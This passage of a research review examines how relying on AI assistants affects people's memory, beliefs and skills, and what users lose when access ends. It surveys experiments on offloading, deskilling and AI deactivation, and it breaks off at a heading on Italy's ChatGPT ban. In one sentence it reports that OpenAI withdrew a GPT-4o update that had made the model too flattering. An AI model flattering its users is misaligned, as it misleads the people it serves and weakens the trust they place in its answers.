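A stronger kind of experiment gives people a written store, lets them learn to trust it, and then takes it away. In a method Kelly and Risko have used, people study a list of words and write each one down. In the early rounds they can consult their list during the test. In the last round they write a list as before but can't use it. Half the participants know this in advance, while the others find out only when the test begins. Since both groups have seen and written the same words, any difference in recall must come from what they expected.

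In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025) ran two experiments like this, with 40 students in each. People who had their lists in front of them reproduced nearly all 20 words in each early round. The last list had 48 words, six from each of eight categories. Those who had expected to be able to look at this list recalled far fewer words than those who had known they would have to rely on memory, by more than two standard deviations in both experiments. They also did worse when they only had to say whether a word had been on the list. In the first experiment, they recognised 68% of the words, compared with 85% for the other group, and wrongly accepted 20% of new words, compared with 11%.

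People who had trusted the list recalled words from fewer of the eight categories, so they recalled nothing from some of them. Tom at least knows there is home insurance to look for. But if people who rely on an outside store sometimes forget a whole topic, they may have no reason to look for it, as with Tom and the savings account.

That conclusion is uncertain, because Lu and colleagues had earlier found that people remembered the general theme of a list even when they forgot the words. Magen and Tomer-Offen suggest that the results differ because the material did. Lu's lists had 10 to 15 words on a single theme, so the theme was hard to miss. What people tell an assistant over several years is probably more like the long, jumbled list.

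People also use assistants to remember what they have to do. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, studied this with 320 students, who sorted words from non-words on a screen. They also had to remember that if a particular word appeared, such as DUNE, they should press the space bar and type its partner, MANOR. Some students first did the task with reminders on the screen. Before a second round with new word pairs, the researchers told them that reminders were either certain to appear or had a 50% chance of appearing. In fact, about half of these students got reminders and the rest didn't. Other students never heard anything about reminders and never had any. These were the average scores in the second round:

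| What people expected | Correct with reminders | Correct without reminders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reminders for certain | 76% | 15% |
| A 50% chance of reminders | 75% | 21% |
| No reminders | – | 24% and 29% (two groups) |

Students' scores fell by 61 percentage points when promised reminders failed to appear, but most of that drop was the loss of the help the reminders had given. In the same part of the study, students who had never expected help scored 29%, which was 14 points higher than those who had trusted the reminders. Those 14 points are the part of the loss that came from relaxing. The figures are rough because each round had only four words to respond to.

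Dupre and Ball also interrupted people during the wait to ask what they were thinking about. Those who were sure they would get a reminder were thinking about the word pairs roughly 15% of the time, compared with roughly 40% for those who expected none. An earlier study by the same team found no such difference, perhaps because its participants had used reminders only once and hadn't yet learned to trust them.

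Students with a 50% chance of a reminder had good reason to remember the words themselves, and they did think about them more often than people who felt certain of a reminder. But without reminders they scored 21%, which was not clearly better than the 15% scored by those who felt certain. An assistant that remembers most of what a user tells it might therefore leave that user nearly as badly prepared as one that never fails, and the user would have to rely on their own memory more often.

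### Trying to remember, and what saving is good for

People don't necessarily forget information they store outside their own memory. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments with 172 people in each. Participants copied arrangements of pictures on a tablet and could see only the original or their copy at any one time. They could memorise several pictures before switching, or switch often to reduce the effort of memorising.

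In the first experiment, the original opened at once for half the participants and after a two-second delay for the rest. People with no delay looked at the original more often (3.6 times per arrangement, compared with 2.3) and finished sooner, even after the researchers subtracted the delays. But in a later surprise test, they put 5.9 of 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for people who had waited.

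In the third experiment, some people had to copy one picture at a time, so they hardly had to remember anything. Those who didn't know about the later test placed only 1.8 of 12 pictures correctly, while those who knew placed 4.2, which was not reliably worse than people who had copied as they liked. But those who knew took 45 seconds over each arrangement instead of 35, so they lost much of the time that switching can save.

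These results suggest that much of the harm from using a store comes from losing the reason to learn. A person who intends to learn something can make up most of the difference, though it takes some extra time. But in ordinary life, nobody warns Tom that he will have to recall the insurance details himself.

Forgetting can also be useful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes an experiment in which Storm and Stone had 20 students study two computer files, each a list of ten nouns, for 20 seconds apiece. In half the trials, students saved the first file before opening the second, and in the rest they just closed it. They remembered more of the second file when they had saved the first, and a further study with 48 students found the same. The benefit disappeared when students thought the first file might not save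 properly, or when it held too little to interfere with remembering the second.

This is close to the theory's account of couples. In both cases, trusting the store frees a person's attention but also leaves them without the information if the store fails.

### What people recall after working with AI

Few experiments have measured what people remember after using an AI assistant for ordinary work. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) studied 54 people who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help. Margondai and colleagues report that 83% of those who used the language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. The language model users also felt less ownership of their essays than the other writers did.

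The study is small, and Kohrs and colleagues have since published a critique of its analysis and reporting. Even if the figure is right, it may be weak evidence about memory. People find it easier to quote sentences they wrote themselves, and Tom couldn't quote a letter that Ruth wrote to the insurer for him, even if he had read and signed it. A better test would measure whether people could still state the essay's argument a week later, and compare them with people who had worked with a human co-writer.

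The studies of chatbots and false memories don't answer this question, because the researchers set out to mislead people. There is slightly better evidence on whether people remember which ideas were their own. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* usually knew which work was theirs, but someone who has worked with an assistant for years has far more to keep track of.

None of these studies tested whether relying on an assistant weakens memory in general. Forgetting a list because it is written down is different from becoming worse at learning lists. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence on both sides from older technologies. People who habitually used satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory, which declined faster over three years. But a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults found a lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used technology. Healthier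 people may find technology easier to use, so the second result doesn't show that technology protects against impairment, though it does make a general decline harder to assume.

*The Memory Paradox* (Oakley, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowing something from having location information, which is knowing where to find it. A student can remember that an AI system can explain photosynthesis without remembering how plants turn sunlight into energy. The difference matters when the assistant is unavailable, because a hint can only bring back what a person has already learned. The fruit stands helped Lulu remember Peachland because she had once learned the name. They would not have helped someone who had only ever known that Lulu knew it.

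### Do people notice?

People do notice in one sense, because they respond to how reliable a store seems. In experiments by Schooler and Storm and by Storm and Stone, people relied less on a store when they had seen it fail. But they can respond to reliability without any idea of how much they have stopped learning. To prepare for losing an assistant, they would need to know what they could still recall without it.

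There is evidence that people who use search engines mistake access to information for having learned it. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) reports a 2015 finding by Fisher, Goddu and Keil that searching the internet led people to rate the knowledge in their own heads more highly. Ward reached a similar conclusion in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021). Among the studies that Gong and Yang pooled, those on people's confidence in their own memory and thinking showed an average effect of 0.91 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 1.59), so the effect could be anything from small to very large.

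Wegner and colleagues warned in 1985 that couples can have the same false feeling of knowing. A search engine answers even faster than Ruth did when Tom called up the stairs, so people have little occasion to notice that they didn't know the answer themselves. Looking things up may also make people more likely to do it again. Storm reports that using the internet to find one piece of information affects how likely people are to rely on it for others. If they rely on it more, they would have fewer chances to find out what they can remember unaided.

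It would be natural to expect AI assistants to make the illusion worse, since they return a finished answer in plain language. Adhikari argues this, partly from personal experience of spending hours questioning AI systems for a thesis and retaining less than expected. The argument treats felt knowledge and actual knowledge as separate quantities that change at each exchange with the system:

knowledge gap = felt knowledge − actual knowledge

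In this model, felt knowledge rises when an answer is fluent, new or reassuring, and falls when the answer reveals something the person hadn't realised they didn't know. Actual knowledge rises when people put ideas together for themselves or make an effort to recall them, and falls when they leave that work to the system. The gap between felt and actual knowledge therefore grows if someone reads one clear explanation after another without trying to explain the subject themselves. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Adhikari has not tested it or estimated any of the quantities.

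People who use search engines come away with a higher opinion of their own memory and thinking. In the experiments closest to this question, reported in *Mind or Machine?*, people who looked things up through a conversational digital agent did not. In the second experiment, a more humanlike agent may even have lowered people's opinion of themselves, compared with a less humanlike agent or with thinking alone. The researchers suggest that conversation makes it clearer where a person's own knowledge ends, because it is easier to remember that someone else supplied the answer if it felt like asking someone.

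If that is right, the 1985 warning should apply less to assistants that seem like people, and perhaps less to spouses than Wegner and colleagues feared. But the finding may not carry over to how people now use AI. When people ask an agent a question and hear its reply, they can tell their own contribution from the agent's. This is much harder when an assistant rewrites a paragraph inside the user's own document or brings up a fact the user mentioned last spring. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can still tell the difference after years of that kind of use.

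The experiments also measure how clever or knowledgeable people feel in general. Someone can have a modest opinion of their memory and still be wrong about whether they know their tax reference number. The simplest check would be to ask people which of their own affairs they could manage from memory, then have them try.

### Handing over opinions as well as facts

Ruth gave Tom opinions as well as policy numbers, so he may struggle to choose a car without her. People also ask AI assistants what to buy, whom to hire and whether their partner is treating them badly.

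Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call one form of this belief offloading. They define it as using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief, whether or not the person means to. They give three conditions for it:

1. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI system said, and not merely after reading it.
2. The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
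3. The belief lasts, and goes on guiding what the person thinks and does in other situations.

In one of their examples, a user asks for help wording a message to a romantic partner about something the partner did. If the assistant only supplies the words, the user has offloaded a writing task. But suppose it also calls the partner's behaviour immature. The user starts an argument because of this, and months later still sees the partner's actions as disrespectful. By then the user has adopted the assistant's judgement about the relationship, and might well remember it as their own.

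Guingrich and colleagues distinguish between adopting an assistant's belief and delegation, in which a person asks for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then makes up their own mind. They also expect one borrowed belief to affect others. Someone who accepts an assistant's view of which newspapers are reliable will believe a great deal of what they read there without consulting the assistant again.

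The paper is almost entirely conceptual. It contains no experiment, and its table of effects on politics, work, health and education lists possibilities the researchers reasoned out. They cite studies in which messages written by language models changed people's views on policy, and others in which people preferred a model's advice to an expert's. Those studies mainly address whether an AI system can influence a belief or a choice. They don't establish that the belief lasts for months or spreads to other subjects, which Guingrich and colleagues list as questions for future research.

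The definition also has two problems. The paper presents its three conditions as jointly necessary, but later allows that a case may count before the belief has lasted. And the conditions describe plenty of ordinary human influence. Tom's opinion of their neighbours may have come from Ruth, guided how he treats them and stayed with him for thirty years. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system composes a view, whereas a human witness passes on one that they hold, but Ruth composes views too. They give a better reason for concern when they point out that millions of people consult the same few systems, so a change to one model could move many people's opinions in the same direction.

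Margondai and colleagues describe a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) of 319 people who used generative AI at work, covering 936 examples of its use. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported, which fits the idea that trust in AI can replace judgement. But this is a correlation in self-reported data, and people may sensibly have trusted the AI more on easier tasks.

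If belief offloading happens as Guingrich and colleagues describe, losing the assistant would affect opinions differently from facts. The person would lose a policy number that only the assistant had stored. They would keep a belief they had firmly adopted, but might be unable to give the reasons for it or tell whether those reasons still applied. Someone who had never settled on a view, and had asked the assistant each time, would be more like Tom at the car dealer's, who has all the facts but doesn't know what he thinks.

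## How do people perform when the AI is taken away?

People leave skills to AI as well as things they know, such as policy numbers and opinions. These skills include solving equations, writing programs and spotting a growth during a medical examination, and they can't be saved in a file for later. To find out what happens to them, researchers give people AI for a while, take it away and test them. In some studies, people then did worse than others who had never had AI. In others they did about as well, and in a few they did slightly better.

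### Why someone might do badly

Suppose Tom has used an assistant for his tax returns for years, then has to fill one in alone and does badly. He may never have learned how, because the assistant did even his first return. He may have known how ten years ago and become rusty. Or he may still know how, but an hour of arithmetic feels unreasonable after years of instant answers, so he gives up halfway.

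Tom files the same bad return in each case, but how easily he can recover depends on the cause. If he has only stopped trying, a fine might be enough to make him try again. If he is rusty, he will probably relearn the skill faster than he first learned it. If he never learned it, he has to start from the beginning.

Researchers also need different evidence for each. To show that a skill has faded, they have to know that people once had it. To show that AI got in the way of learning, they need a comparison group of similar people who learned the same thing without it. Loss of effort is the hardest to identify, because people who aren't trying perform much like people who lack the skill.

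Most of these studies include a group that works without AI throughout, because people who lose the AI are best compared with people who never had help. The same comparison was useful for the students whose promised reminders failed to appear.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

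In the first, 354 people worked through 15 increasingly difficult fraction problems. About half had a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The instructions had mentioned that ChatGPT would be missing for some problems, but not which. People could skip problems, and nobody lost money for a wrong or skipped answer.

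The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. These were the results on the final three questions, after the exclusions:

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
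| 2. Fractions (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is the most dramatic and the least trustworthy. Liu and colleagues wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. The rule worked as intended in the control group, but people with the assistant could stay in by copying three answers, even if they couldn't do fractions. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with AI. If everyone removed would have failed all three final problems, the full groups would have tied at about 55%. That is the worst case, but it means the first experiment can't establish much by itself.

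Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to avoid this problem. All 667 people first did three easy fractions without help, and the researchers left out those who couldn't solve any of them or who failed the attention check. This time they lost similar shares of the two groups (12% with AI and 13% without). The control group also had a sidebar, with worked examples, that disappeared when the assistant did, so a sudden change to the screen couldn't explain the result. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not significant.

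The reading experiment started with 201 people and screened them with one easy question. Both differences were significant, but "skips" included any answer given in under five seconds, which is too little time to read the texts.

Giving up accounts for at most about half of the gap. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in the first experiment, the failure rate among people who had lost the AI was 17 percentage points higher than in the control group, while their skip rate was nine points higher. The differences were six and three points in the second experiment, and 13 and seven in the third. Half is an upper limit because some of the people who skipped would have got the answer wrong anyway. The rest of the gap consists of wrong answers, some of which may have come from people who tried less hard without skipping. Others may have come from people who had practised less, since the control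 group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by themselves and someone who copied the answers had not.

The lack of any reward matters too. A person with nothing to gain from a fraction problem may sensibly give up when it becomes tedious, and would probably persist longer with a tax return. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either.

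### Were the people who asked for answers harmed most?

At the end of the second experiment, people who had been given the assistant reported how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. These results suggest, but do not establish, that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is safe.

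The researchers randomly assigned people to have an assistant, but each person chose how to use it. People who asked for answers may have been less interested, more tired or worse at difficult fractions than people who asked for hints. If so, they would have done worse at the end however they had used the assistant. The groups had similar scores on the three easy fractions at the start, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because people who can solve one-step problems may still struggle with a three-step problem or get bored ten minutes later.

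In the same data, the 12% who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group. Neither group got help from AI, so AI can't explain the difference. The people who ignored the assistant were presumably better at fractions or keener on them. Differences between people could also explain some of the gap for those who asked for answers, who scored 12 points below the control group.

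### Skills people never learned

Most adults have seen fractions before, so those experiments mainly measure practice and effort. To study learning, researchers need material that is new to the participants.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. Half had an assistant running on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

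The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix the errors themselves, which is probably how they learned to find them.

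Scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Seven people asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%. Four had the AI write everything and averaged 39%. The highest average, 86%, came from only two people, who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood. Anthropic, where the research took place, says the analysis doesn't show that these habits caused the scores.

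The sample is small, the quiz came straight after the task, and the programmers didn't need to know Trio afterwards. The nearest thing to a replication is the researchers' own pilot with 20 people, which found an even larger gap. Earlier pilots, which used another recruitment site, failed because about a third of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. Around a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

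The experiment also had no group that got help from a person. A programmer whose colleague writes the code for him may learn just as little about Trio. The experiment can show that people learn less when something else does the work, but it doesn't show that help from AI is worse for learning than help from a person.

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had textbooks and other traditional resources.

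KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the control group, but scored 17% lower than that group on a test without the chatbot. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems than the control group and did about as well on the test.

Because the researchers decided who got which kind of help, the tutor condition is much better evidence than the scores of people who chose to ask for hints. But the tutor differed from the ordinary chatbot in both the hints and the teachers' input, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The tutor also didn't improve test scores, despite a very large gain in practice scores, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought these students were far ahead.

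*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a paper on how to test what people learn from AI, argues that results like those of Bastani, Liu and Shen don't establish a lasting loss of skill. People who score lower than the control group may have improved less rather than got worse. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available to some of them, then alone again. Average scores rose by 1.95 points for people who had no AI, by 1.66 when asking the AI was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. The differences are weak evidence because they miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Since every group improved on average, the averages show at worst that people with AI gained less skill.

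Some evidence suggests that the shortfall lasts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. A 45-day delay is long for this research, but the test followed a single period of study rather than years of habitual use.

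*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looked for the same pattern outside experiments. It covers millions of answers on a commercial mathematics platform, up to eleven quarters after the release of ChatGPT, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. Because nobody assigned these students to use AI, the researchers relied on differences in how easily problems could be handed to a chatbot and in whether students worked under supervision. The study is reasonable support for the Turkish result on a much larger scale, but other changes over those years could have affected the same problems.

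### People who did no worse

Several experiments found no harm. In the largest, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. Participants had to study a short report, work out what was wrong and reply with a solution. About half had an assistant running on GPT-4.1.

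With AI, scores rose by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.83 in the more educated group, which closed three-quarters of the gap between them. The researchers then took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem to the boss, who supposedly hadn't read the email yet, and to answer two multiple-choice questions about the material.

Most of the benefit of using AI disappeared when it was taken away, but people who had used it did no worse than the control group. Among less educated people, those who had used AI did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. The gain among more educated people was 0.07 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

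Two differences may help explain why these people's performance held up when that of Liu and colleagues' participants didn't. First, the Argentines could earn up to about $18 in gift cards, depending on how well they did in both parts, so they had a reason to keep trying. Second, the Americans had to solve new problems, while the Argentines had to explain a case they had just worked on, which the AI may have just explained to them. Cruces and colleagues say that the gains "carried over", not that people learned, because nobody had to diagnose a second business. They also suspect that about 13% of the control group secretly used AI, which would have made any difference between the groups harder to detect, whichever group did better.

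Among people who had the assistant, those who asked it for a lot of help and spent a long time on the task did well in the follow-up, when they worked without it. Those who asked for as much help but finished quickly had submitted equally good emails, but scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower in the follow-up. As with the fractions, people chose how to work, so this doesn't prove that spending longer would have helped the people who finished quickly.

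Other experiments point the same way:

- Wiles and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 for data-science tasks. According to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), they did better while they had it, but afterwards they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. Shen and Tamkin report that Wiles's team compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while it is on.
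- Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people at the time and neither improved nor harmed their later performance, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*.
- Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision. Those who had been allowed an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it, and most of the gain was still there a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* adds that the people who gained had mostly used it to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains when it went.

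These results are evidence against the claim that using AI simply makes people worse at things. An assistant that explains an idea to someone who wants to understand it is doing roughly what a good teacher does. But people can't easily tell from their own results whether they are learning. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). After a round without AI, people who had used it earlier rated their own success higher than the control group rated theirs, although they had not done reliably better. People who rely on an outside store of information misjudge what they remember in much the same way.

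### Do experienced people lose a skill?

None of this concerns people who were already good at a task. The most often cited evidence about them comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. It takes over part of an expert's job, though it isn't an assistant that anyone can talk to.

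Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centres then randomly chose which examinations to do with AI. The researchers looked only at the examinations done without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

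A fall of that size would matter to patients, because finding adenomas gives doctors a chance to prevent cancer. But there was no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. The review notes that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that detection may have been changing anyway, for example with the season. The association remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences.

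If the AI did cause the fall, these doctors may not have lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they had practised for years. It seems more likely that they had got used to a machine pointing things out and looked less carefully when it was off. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly to blame. The study can't show whether the doctors' skill or their attention declined. They would need retraining if they had lost the skill, but if they had only stopped looking carefully, making them aware of it might be enough.

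A Norwegian study with a better design didn't find the same thing. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' characteristics, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods.

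This doesn't rule out a small loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI had gone were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period, too few to say much about them. The two studies also measured different things, adenomas in the Polish one and polyps by size in the Norwegian one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If the problem is attention, switching back and forth might make it worse.

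AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than those who trained without it. But the study compared only six doctors, so one unusually good trainee could explain the difference. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its findings a reassuring signal. Overall, the colonoscopy research doesn't establish that doctors lose skill by using AI, but it gives reason to check.

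### Two weeks without an assistant

These studies all test people on a task the researchers picked. Zhao and her team studied something closer to real loss by taking AI away from people who already used it in their daily lives.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and agreed to give up AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used AI for practical purposes, and a fifth said they had never used it socially.

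Compared with the one-day group, people who went without AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations. They saw more people in person and felt more supported. Their mood and the time they spent working didn't change significantly. The study didn't measure how much work they got done or how good it was.

Two weeks after the break ended, when everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely. It also reported a greater sense of competence, by 0.18 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues measured this by asking people how capable they felt. They never tested what anyone could do unaided, before or after the break, so the result doesn't show that people regain their abilities when they stop relying on AI. The difference in competence also wasn't significant at the end of the break, when people had just gone longest without help, and appeared only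 once they had AI back. Perhaps they felt more competent because they took some pride in having coped, without having got any better at tasks such as writing reports.

Dropout makes the result less certain. By the end of the two weeks, 86% of the 14-day group were still answering the surveys, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and only 442 people answered the later follow-up. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which works if the people who left resembled those who stayed in the ways that matter. The sample was also limited to people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who couldn't do their jobs without it would presumably have refused, so the study probably missed those with the most to lose.

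In 7.7% of the written comments from the 14-day group, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would normally have sought from AI. They asked relatives for recipes and worked through ideas with colleagues. These comments came from perhaps 20 people and don't show how often they asked or whether the answers were good. Still, they suggest that people can replace some of an assistant's general knowledge by asking someone else, if they know whom to ask.

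Two weeks without an assistant seems to have given some participants a reason to find out who around them knows about cooking or contracts. In transactive memory terms, they went back to using location information about other people, and some may have acquired more of it. This could also help explain why they felt less lonely, since asking someone for a recipe usually leads to talking about other things. In a statistical analysis, more time spent socialising and greater satisfaction with it each accounted for part of the fall in loneliness. The analysis was exploratory, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

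Asking friends and colleagues for help might not work so well if everyone lost AI at the same time. Those in this study could still use ChatGPT, and some of them may have passed on its answers. If a whole office leaves contracts to an assistant for some years, there may be nobody there who understands them.

### What short studies can say about years of reliance

Nobody knows how large the effect would be after five years. The loss of six percentage points after a quarter of an hour could build up, level off or disappear as people adapt, so it can't be multiplied to estimate the loss after longer use. Liu and colleagues tested people within moments of removing the AI and say they don't know whether the effect lasts even for hours.

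How long the poor performance lasts probably depends on its cause. The drop in effort seems most likely to be temporary. Someone who has lost an assistant for good soon learns how long a job takes without one, and an employer or the tax office will eventually require them to finish it. Missed learning is more likely to build up. A programmer who never learned how the Trio library works still doesn't know a year later, and by then may have skipped learning a dozen other libraries too. But people who use an assistant for years also have more chances to ask it for explanations.

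We have the least evidence about skills that fade. The Polish doctors had used AI for three months at most. One study followed chatbot users for longer than a single session. *Verification Learning Theory* describes how Rani and colleagues had people judge whether claims were true, sometimes after a dialogue with an AI. Over four weeks, their accuracy without the AI fell. But everyone in the study used AI, so boredom or harder claims later in the study could explain the drop.

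These studies also used older AI systems. The students in Turkey had GPT-4 and the programmers had GPT-4o, and both groups had to ask for each piece of help and do something with the answer. Current systems can often finish a day's work by themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from such systems because people have less to do when using them. That seems a fair guess, but their experiment didn't test it.

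In the laboratory studies, people lost an assistant they had used for less than an hour and that knew nothing about them. Taking it away could show what they had failed to practise, but not what the jeweller would lose along with several years of notes on stock and clients. Zhao's participants had at least been using their own accounts for a month or more. Those who had held their accounts longest had the largest fall in loneliness, while daily time on ChatGPT made no difference, which hints that the length of a habit matters. But nobody asked them to do any of their usual ChatGPT tasks without it.

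## How do people lose an assistant in practice, and what can they carry to the next one?

Zhao's participants knew when they would get ChatGPT back, and their notes and old chats were presumably waiting for them. People who lose an assistant outside an experiment may have no warning and may get only part of it back. What they lose depends on whether the model goes, the stored user memory goes, or both do:

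| How access ends | For how long | Warning | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Usually hours | None | Model and memory, until the service returns |
| National ban | Four weeks in Italy in 2023 | Hardly any | Model and memory, until the ban ends |
| Model retired or changed | Usually for good | None to a few weeks | The model, but not the memory |
| Stored memory erased or corrupted | For good, unless there is a copy | A confirmation prompt at most | The memory, but not the model |
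| Account closed | Possibly for good | Varies | Everything in the account |
| Price rise | Until the user pays | Usually some | Paid features, or the whole service |
| Change of employer | For good | Often a notice period | Whatever is in the work account |

Outages are common. On 25 November 2026, some ChatGPT users had trouble for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). In March, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was down for about ten hours (Caixin Global, 2026). Switching to a rival assistant doesn't always help. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed at once on a Thursday in September, according to OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary of outage data, attributes a significant share of AI downtime to cloud companies, and several assistants may depend on the same company.

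Bucher's vanished folders are still the clearest case of erased memory. A smaller loss may have occurred on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI warned that some voice conversations might not be saving to users' chat history (APIStatus.watch, *OpenAI outage on Nov 30, 2026*, 2026). Someone who talked through a decision with ChatGPT that evening might have found out only weeks later that the conversation hadn't been saved.

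The best-documented retirement is that of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu (2026) recounts its history in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when GPT-5 came out, restored it after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The model had also changed while it was still available. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update that had made it too flattering, and by late September ChatGPT could switch a sensitive conversation to another model regardless of which one the user had chosen, so users could lose GPT-4o mid-chat even while ChatGPT still offered it.

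There seem to be no well-documented cases of what someone lost through a closed account, a price rise or a change of job. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) classifies 0.08% of the problems that users report with language models as account suspension and 1.51% as downtime and maintenance. But people may be less likely to post about a closed account than about an outage that thousands of others have noticed. The closest example to a workplace case is an August 2025 post by someone who lost GPT-4o because they were "stuck on a teams account".

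### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

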